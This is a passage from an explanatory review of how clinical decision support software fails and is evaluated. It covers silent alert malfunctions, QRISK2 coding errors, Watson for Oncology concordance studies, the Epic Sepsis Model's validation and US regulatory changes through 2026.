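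A silent trial would reveal low precision before it causes harm. The software runs on real orders without showing its warnings to doctors, and pharmacists review a sample of the warnings to see how many deserved a doctor's attention. After launch, the hospital also has to review a sample of overrides, because the override rate does not distinguish sensible dismissals from dangerous ones. Nor does the rate measure how often doctors accept wrong advice. Kwan and colleagues found that only 17 of the 122 trials had considered alert fatigue in designing or delivering the system.

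### Rules that stop without anyone noticing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, 18.1% of the patients who had follow-up tests developed an underactive thyroid within 18 months and 7.3% an overactive one. Because of this risk, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

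In February 2013 a researcher was demonstrating this alert when it failed to appear for several test patients. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40.

The fault was hard to see because it took effect slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Wright and colleagues estimate that the system failed to show 9,774 of an expected 33,293 alerts. The number of patients affected was smaller, since one patient can trigger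 the same alert many times.

The team then plotted the daily count for all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so both were always false and the alert never appeared. Staff were supposed to log every change, but the log had no entry for this one. The researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

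Users notice faults that produce too many alerts much sooner than faults that stop alerts, because a screen with a missing alert looks normal to a doctor, who then has nothing to report. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders for mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests, and many users complained immediately.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospital executives responsible for clinical software, and 27 of the 29 who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. Executives who had seen such faults may have been more likely to reply. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar faults at other organizations and in other record systems, often after someone had updated a code or upgraded the software.

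Regression testing would have caught the fault in the lead-screening alert. After every change, staff or software run a fixed set of test patients through all the rules, including those nobody meant to alter, and check that the right alerts appear. This testing would have caught the amiodarone fault only if someone had prescribed the drug to a new test patient through the normal ordering screen, with a start date more than a year in the past. A saved test patient would have kept the old code, so the alert would still have appeared and the test would have passed.

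Hospitals can also monitor the number of alerts each day. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six statistical methods all detected known malfunctions in four decision support systems. Spotting a new fault as it develops is harder, especially when the count falls gradually, as it did for amiodarone.

A retrieval-based planner could miss patients' recorded weights with just as little warning if a hospital moved them to a new field and the planner still searched the old one.

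### A correct formula with the wrong inputs

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English general practitioners use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Many used a version inside SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. In April 2016, TPP found that this version had been giving some patients the wrong score, in some cases since 2009.

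The QRISK2 formula was correct, but SystmOne stored diagnoses in one coding system, CTV3, while QRISK2 used another, Read 2. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP had made errors translating between them and that some codes were missing. If a patient's record listed a relevant disease under a missing code, the calculator would treat the patient as not having it. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, across about 2,600 practices.

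Pulse's *In full*, which reproduces NHS England's letter to practices, reports that the scores were wrong only when the calculator filled in its answers from the patient's record. If a doctor cleared the form and typed in the same facts, the score was right. The online calculator was also right. Typing in sample patients would therefore not have revealed the fault. To find it, a tester had to start from coded records, let the software fill in the form, and compare the result with the online calculator.

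Most of the errors were small, and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), described the overall risk to patients as low. Their size may explain why the fault lasted so long, since a slightly wrong score still looks plausible. The errors mattered mainly near a treatment threshold. At the time, NICE recommended offering a statin above a risk of 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so a patient with a true risk of 10.5% and a displayed risk of 9.5% would have missed that offer. A validation study that reported only the average error would have understated the problem. It should also have counted the patients whom the error moved across a threshold.

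### Advice that has gone out of date

The 10% threshold was recent, as NICE had used 20% until 2014. Software with the old threshold could correctly calculate a patient's risk as 15% and still fail to suggest a statin. After each update, testers can catch this by running the cases where the old and new guidelines differ, here patients with a risk between 10% and 20%. This check takes little work, whereas Garg and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand new tests of a system's effectiveness each time medical knowledge advances.

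Guidelines sometimes lag behind the evidence. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, drew up a treatment plan from the most recent US and international guidelines. They left out one group of painkillers, the cyclooxygenase inhibitors, because of new evidence about their safety, particularly in people with heart disease. The guidelines still discussed these drugs as an option. A program that followed the guidelines might have recommended one, and a test that used the same guidelines as its answer key would have marked the recommendation correct. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to follow drug safety warnings and new trials as well as the guidelines.

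### Five guidelines for one patient

Boyd and colleagues wrote their plan for an invented patient, a 79-year-old woman with five conditions of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis (weak bones), osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes breathing difficult. They followed the guideline for each condition and kept the plan as simple and cheap as they could, choosing generic drugs and combining tasks where possible.

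The patient would still take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, at five different times, for $406 a month. She would also have 14 other things to do, including exercise, diet and checks on her feet and blood sugar. Several of the drugs work against each other. Naproxen for her joints can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. The diuretic can raise her blood sugar and make her diabetes drug less effective. Naproxen and aspirin together increase the risk of bleeding. The advice on exercise may also conflict if diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, because the osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautions that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

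Many older people have several diseases, as she does. In 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, a US public insurance programme, had at least three chronic conditions. Yet only four of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed addressed older people with several diseases, and none discussed the burden of the whole treatment on the patient.

A retrieval-based planner could find all five of the right guidelines, quote them accurately and still produce this plan. The planner would pass a check of its citations and a test with one disease per case. An automated check for drug interactions would catch some of the problems, since 12 drugs form 66 pairs and software can look up each one. But it would not show whether the patient can manage 19 doses a day, or which drugs she could best do without. Testing for that requires cases with several diseases, and doctors or pharmacists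 experienced in treating older people to judge each plan as a whole. They will sometimes disagree, as the meningitis specialists did over MYCIN.

Kwan and colleagues measured success in the trials by whether patients received the care that the system recommended. That is a reasonable measure for a vaccination. But if this patient's doctor followed every recommendation, the system would get a perfect score even though she might be worse off.

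## Watson for Oncology and the Epic Sepsis Model: adoption before independent testing

Most studies of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for choosing cancer treatments, measured how often the software recommended what doctors had already chosen.

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in about 2014. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT. The only studies of the program by then were conference abstracts, and all but one came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors.

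Andrew Norden, a former IBM executive, told STAT that the company had not needed a trial before launch, and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, so the benefit is obvious. Most cancer patients would get reasonable treatment without Watson, so any benefit would be smaller, and bad advice could leave some worse off.

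### How Watson ranked treatments

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, such as cancer stage and any earlier treatment. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). It also listed supporting journal articles.

The ranking came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They decided which facts mattered and which treatments Watson should recommend, and the training took no account of whether patients had lived or died. STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors work through bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, there was little evidence for any option, but the doctors still had to choose a colour. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one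 of them said.

The hospital defended this approach. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should have access to that experience. This is a reasonable case for a second opinion from one New York hospital, but some users thought they were getting something broader. A medical director in Florida told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation".

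Watson searched the literature for supporting articles, but those articles did not determine how it ranked treatments. In a retrieval-based planner, the retrieved passages are meant to determine the advice. Watson could therefore cite studies that did not fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, described cases in which Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

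### How Manipal reached 93%

The highest agreement rate for breast cancer came from Manipal Hospitals in India, which had adopted Watson. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's advice for 638 patients with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together. They reported 93% agreement.

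Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, explains how the study reached that number. Initially, the board's treatment matched Watson's green recommendation in 46% of cases. Counting the orange options too raised agreement to 73%. Because treatments had changed since the board first met, the researchers then asked the board whether it had changed its mind about the remaining cases, and agreement rose to 93%.

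The board and Watson at first agreed on about 466 cases and disagreed on 172. The board then reconsidered only the disagreements, and about 127 of them became agreements. Because it did not reconsider the 466 agreements, concordance could only rise. If it had reconsidered them and changed its mind on a tenth, each time to a treatment that Watson had not listed, concordance would have been about 86%.

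Coiera also objects to counting the orange options without saying how many there were, since a program that lists ten treatments will match the board more often than one that lists two. Two trained oncology fellows read the records and entered the data, which may have been the hardest part of the job. A planner that searches the record itself would have to do that part without them.

### Why agreement varied so much

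*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson. In one Chinese study, concordance ranged from 11.9% for stomach cancer to 95.8% for ovarian cancer, although these groups had only 42 and 24 patients. At a hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project. Their director told STAT that Watson relied too heavily on American studies.

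Some disagreements between Watson and doctors arose from which drugs patients could get. In another Chinese study, concordance for metastatic breast cancer was 27.5%, and 40.5% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs not yet available in China. In South Korea, concordance for metastatic bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurers began to cover newer biologic drugs. Doctors switched to them, while Watson continued to recommend the older chemotherapy. A hospital that had measured concordance only before the change would have had a badly outdated figure.

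Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer in three of the studies, which is the best argument for concordance. In one, on stomach cancer, they survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the other patients. But, as with low doses of apixaban, doctors may have departed from the standard treatment mainly in patients who were already likely to do worse. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for one of the two bowel cancer studies, where advanced disease was associated with both lower concordance and shorter survival.

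### What a disagreement means

Using concordance to measure performance assumes that the experts' choice is right and that every disagreement matters equally. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, tested both assumptions at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They compared 313 pairs, each matching Watson's green recommendations with the treatment a patient had actually received. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's, much as MYCIN's judges had done.

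| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments (not reviewed) | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

Watson's treatment exactly matched the hospital's in 53% of pairs. The panel rejected Watson's treatment in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%), so many of the mismatches were not errors by Watson. In 19 of those 47 pairs, only Watson's treatment was acceptable, but a concordance study would have marked Watson wrong.

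Two matching treatment choices can also both be wrong. The panel never saw the 166 identical pairs, but it rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it did see, so some of the identical treatments were probably unacceptable too.

Even this study provides little evidence about harm. The panel defined "unacceptable" as out of line with the hospital's practice, which had changed since some of the patients were treated. One rejected Watson regimen was too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer, and another carried a risk of bleeding and cost more than the hospital's choice. Counting unacceptable recommendations gives these the same weight as a treatment that was only out of date. IBM funded the study, and the researchers included only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, so Watson might do worse elsewhere.

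Concordance is least useful where doctors depend most on the software. Scientific American reported that generalists at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, so concordance there would be close to perfect whether the advice was good or bad.

### The 2018 documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed the errors to the way IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained Watson, using a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones and the preferences of a few specialists instead of guidelines.

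IBM said instead that Watson's recommendations drew on data from real patients, that the training covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used the product, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The two accounts may partly overlap, because in the bladder cancer training that STAT had watched a year earlier, doctors first worked through scenarios and planned to add real cases from their hospital later.

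Invented cases are a problem for testing as well as training. They contain only the facts their author thought of, so they are likely to leave out complications such as a second illness or a missing test result. A program trained on invented cases can do well on more of them and still fail on real patients.

In 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. *Francisco Partners to Acquire IBM's Healthcare Data and Analytics* does not list Watson for Oncology among the products. TechTarget quotes a consultant who thought IBM had never recovered from its early missteps in cancer care.

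### A sepsis score inside the record system

Unlike Watson, which gave advice when someone asked for it, the Epic Sepsis Model runs continuously in the background and is meant to warn staff before sepsis develops. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early.

Epic Systems makes medical record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *AI Model for Predicting Sepsis Showed Little Benefit Over Human Prediction* (2024). Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 as part of that software, so hospitals that already used Epic did not have to connect a separate product. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It is a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100.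 The software updates the score every 20 minutes, and Epic recommended setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the formula was proprietary, and hospitals had little independent evidence of how well it would work on their own patients.

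### What the alerts looked like in Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital admissions between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that describes accuracy, which is a different measure. A program that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 93% for these patients.

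At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, or 18%. It caught 843 of the patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709.

For every 1,000 admissions, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22, or about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.

Even a correct alert helps only if the doctor has not already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, or about 5 in every 1,000 admissions and one in every 38 patients flagged. Some of these patients might still not have benefited, if the alert came late or a doctor dismissed it, as doctors do with most prescribing alerts.

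The Michigan team did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two groups defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, which turned out to matter a great deal.

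### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

Suppose a patient has a score of 3 in the morning. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so by one o'clock the score has risen to 12 and an alert appears. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met will count this as two hours' warning from the model, even though the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before the alert.

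Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 admissions to the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score over the whole stay, up to when the patient met the criteria, and up to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test.

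| Scores counted | AUROC | Patients with sepsis flagged, out of 49 per 1,000 admissions | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 38 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 18 | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 10 | 5% |

The model appears to perform well in the first row but no better than guessing in the last, even though the patients are the same. The last row is the closest to what a doctor needs, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases someone had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

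Part of the fall is less damaging to Epic's model, because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what doctors had already done. Its accuracy also dropped most when the researchers excluded scores from after the first blood culture order, which doctors often place because they strongly suspect sepsis.

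Tests of a treatment planner can go wrong in the same way. If the test record includes the specialist's note or the first prescription, the planner can find the answer there and repeat it. The tester has to cut off each record just before the doctor decided.

In response to the study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its positive impact on patient outcomes. This does not contradict the Michigan results, because an alert that is often wrong might still lead to earlier treatment by bringing a nurse to the bedside. But the published results are mixed, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

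### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also changed the prediction target to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ failure in patients with a suspected infection.

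In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had first trained it on local data. Using only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, they found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. When they used only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the updated model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The revision therefore seems to have fixed much of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found.

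False alarms remained common. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they included. At Michigan, it would then flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients, 25 of whom would have sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would flag about 54 of every 1,000, 11 of whom would have sepsis.

In these figures, each patient counts once, and a high score at any time before onset counts as a success. The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. But a nurse looking at one high score wants to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 69 high scores at Michigan, or 24 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

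The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all cases there.

The study's definition of sepsis also excluded cases that doctors missed. A patient counted as a case only after a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so if doctors missed the sepsis altogether, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis and a correct alert was recorded as a false alarm. The study therefore could not show whether the model detected sepsis in the patients for whom a warning would have been most valuable. To find those patients, doctors would have to review a sample of records by hand, including those of patients who never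 received antibiotics.

Patients may also meet the criteria too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the four health systems, the median warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before patients met that definition.

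### Testing the model on a hospital's own patients

The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer alerts but missed many more cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown why. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model locally, even though their figures for the second version were close to Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86).

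Several factors may explain the differences between sites. The Epic Sepsis Model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at specialist hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions and often develop sepsis later in their stay. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they can get a blood count. A hospital can't tell from a national average how well the model will work for its own patients.

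A hospital can find out by running a silent trial on its own patients, which takes a few months for a common condition. It can then choose a threshold, count how many patients each shift would have to assess, and check how often the score rose before a doctor ordered anything. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of the included patients had sepsis, so 10,000 patients would provide about 180 cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

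A silent test can keep a hospital from relying on a model that does not work there, but it cannot show whether alerts change treatment or save lives. The 2026 study did not measure those effects either. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

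## Medical device law: the US exemption for advice a clinician can check, and European certification

Hospitals adopted Watson for Oncology and the Epic Sepsis Model before much independent evidence existed about either. Whether a US company has to show a regulator any evidence before selling decision support depends mainly on whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and must clear or approve many of them before they can be sold. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some decision support from the definition of a device.

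### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts about a patient, clinical studies or guidelines.
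3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is still a device, because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information. Software that advises patients is also a device. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc, a company whose language models deal with patients directly, received FDA device clearance in December 2025.

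All four conditions concern what the software is intended to do. None of them concerns how often its advice is right.

### What independent review requires

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, and how good those data have to be
- how the developer built and validated it, including the results of any clinical studies
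- the relevant facts about the particular patient, including any that are missing.

It should also identify its sources, with the date or version of each guideline. These are recommendations, so a developer can take another approach that still lets the professional review the basis for the advice.

The FDA gives two examples of programs that rank approved drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, points out which studies best match the patient and shows the warnings from each drug's label. The other ranks treatments for depression without providing any of this, so it is a device. The FDA doesn't mention the quality of the ranking in either example.

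A company whose software meets the four conditions doesn't have to submit anything to the FDA before selling it. Device law sets no minimum accuracy for such software and doesn't require external validation, a study of what doctors do with the advice, or evidence that patients benefit. The recommended description of validation may reveal a weak study, but the software doesn't lose its exemption for that reason alone.

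The recommendation can affect whether machine-learning software is exempt. In another example, a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites counts as a device, partly because doctors can't find out whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate. Less information may be enough for software that follows guidelines. The FDA's example of an exempt program for kidney failure relies partly on the evidence described in the guidelines. That evidence can show that a treatment works, but not that the software picks the right treatment for a patient.

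### What changed in January 2026

The Cures Act refers only to "supporting or providing recommendations". In its earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA read those words narrowly and excluded from the exemption software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. It argued that a single answer makes automation bias more likely because the user may accept it without considering other information.

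Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute and was holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without seeking public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size.

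| Type of advice | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Treatment plan for a particular patient | Device | The same policy can apply, for example to a plan for cognitive impairment that a clinician reviews, revises and finalises |
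| Risk score | Device | The same policy can apply to a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not to the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

Under the FDA's new policy, which it calls "enforcement discretion", the software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to apply the rules. A later administration could reverse the policy without going to Congress, so a company that depends on it has less security than one whose software meets all four conditions.

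There is a good argument for the change. If a drug's label gives only one correct dose for a patient, software that adds a second dose just to offer a choice is worse. But the FDA also dropped its warning about single answers and cited no new evidence. Both versions cite the same 2004 paper on automation bias. The revised text still discusses automation bias, but now only in its discussion of independent review, and it emphasises urgent decisions.

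Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, urgent advice failed both the third and fourth conditions for the exemption. The revision considers urgency only under the fourth, and the FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete a leftover reference. The change makes little practical difference because software for urgent decisions is still a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, which seems to cover the Epic Sepsis Model.

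The guidance has no example about language models, although it lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe. The closest examples are the plan for cognitive impairment and a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines. The FDA would regulate the radiology program as a device if it used information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. It helps that a retrieval-based planner can cite the guideline it used, but a language model also draws on its training data, and the guidance does not explain how to treat a recommendation based partly on that data.

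### Is the apixaban planner a device?

The planner that proposes an apixaban dose for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation uses her age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis, all of which are medical information. It would be a device if it analyzed her electrocardiogram itself.

Its recommendation is harder to classify. The FDA accepts a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, and advice on drug use that matches the drug's current label. But "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" is one specific treatment. The label gives only one dose for this patient, so enforcement discretion would probably cover the dose. It might not cover the choice of drug, because other anticoagulants may suit her too. The FDA doesn't explain in its guidance who decides whether only one option is appropriate, or what happens when a planner gives some patients one option but should have given others several.

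The exemption is harder to apply to urgent questions. A doctor starting a patient on apixaban in a clinic usually has time to check the planner's advice against the label, but may not have time when asking how to reverse the drug in a patient who is bleeding into the brain. In a similar example, the FDA treats software that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning as a device. The agency can regulate one function of a product without regulating the others, but a planner that answers any typed question has no separate function for emergencies. The company could state that the planner is not for emergencies, but doctors might use it for them anyway.

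In the version of the plan where the search misses the patient's weight, the planner proposes 5 mg. The FDA recommends that software report missing data, so a planner that never does this would fall short. But a planner designed to report missing weights might do so only 70% of the time. The condition concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, and nobody outside the company has to measure that rate before the planner goes on sale.

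When all the data are present, a good planner could list the patient's age, weight and creatinine beside the label's criteria, and a doctor could check this decision in under a minute. Checking the plan for the 79-year-old with five diseases and 12 drugs would mean reading five guidelines and working out how they conflict. Independent review is much less realistic for this second patient, but the legal condition is the same for both.

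### Being able to check and actually checking

The case for the exemption is strongest when the software resembles a textbook. Doctors have always consulted books and guidelines that no regulator approved, and they are responsible for how they use them. An exempt product can reach doctors sooner and at lower cost, and its developer can add a new guideline the day it appears. Strict rules could also backfire if clinicians turn to uncertified tools instead. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, expect low cost and easy access to keep drawing clinicians to general-purpose chatbots not certified for medical use.

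The main objection is that a doctor who can check the advice may not do so. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are wrong, and a doctor who checks a plan catches 90% of errors. If doctors check every plan, 5 wrong plans get through. If they check one in five, 41 get through. The planner could meet the fourth condition in both cases, because the condition depends on what doctors are able to review. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but such a test could show only that doctors understand the display. Measuring how many errors doctors catch requires giving them wrong advice and seeing what they do.

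Doctors who need advice most may also be least able to judge it. Generalists in Mongolia followed nearly all of Watson's suggestions. They may have read its supporting articles and agreed, but few generalists could tell whether a chemotherapy study applies to their patient.

After harm occurs, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, following notice and a comment period. But someone has to notice the problem first, which took years with SystmOne's heart risk calculator, and device law does not require makers of exempt software to report injuries.

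Regulating more planners as devices would not guarantee good evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies that were done were randomised trials. On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. It had revised its guidance on decision support the day before, and the revised version still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

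### The end of mandatory model cards

Separate rules made disclosure compulsory for some software. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These included who had paid for it, what data it was trained on, how its developers had validated it and how well it performed. Officials called this information a model card. The duty covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so it did not apply to a planner that a hospital bought separately.

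On 26 October 2026, the government finalised a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes the model cards and the duty to manage the tools' risks. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule is otherwise milder than the proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34. The rule, published on 28 October as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

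When it proposed the change, the government argued that nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. This complaint is reasonable if it means that doctors did not read the cards, and it resembles the objection to independent review. But a model card is probably more useful to the committee that chooses a hospital's software than to a doctor with a patient waiting. The committee has time to ask why a company tested its sepsis alert only on its own data, but without the rule the company doesn't have to answer.

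### How Europe classifies the same software

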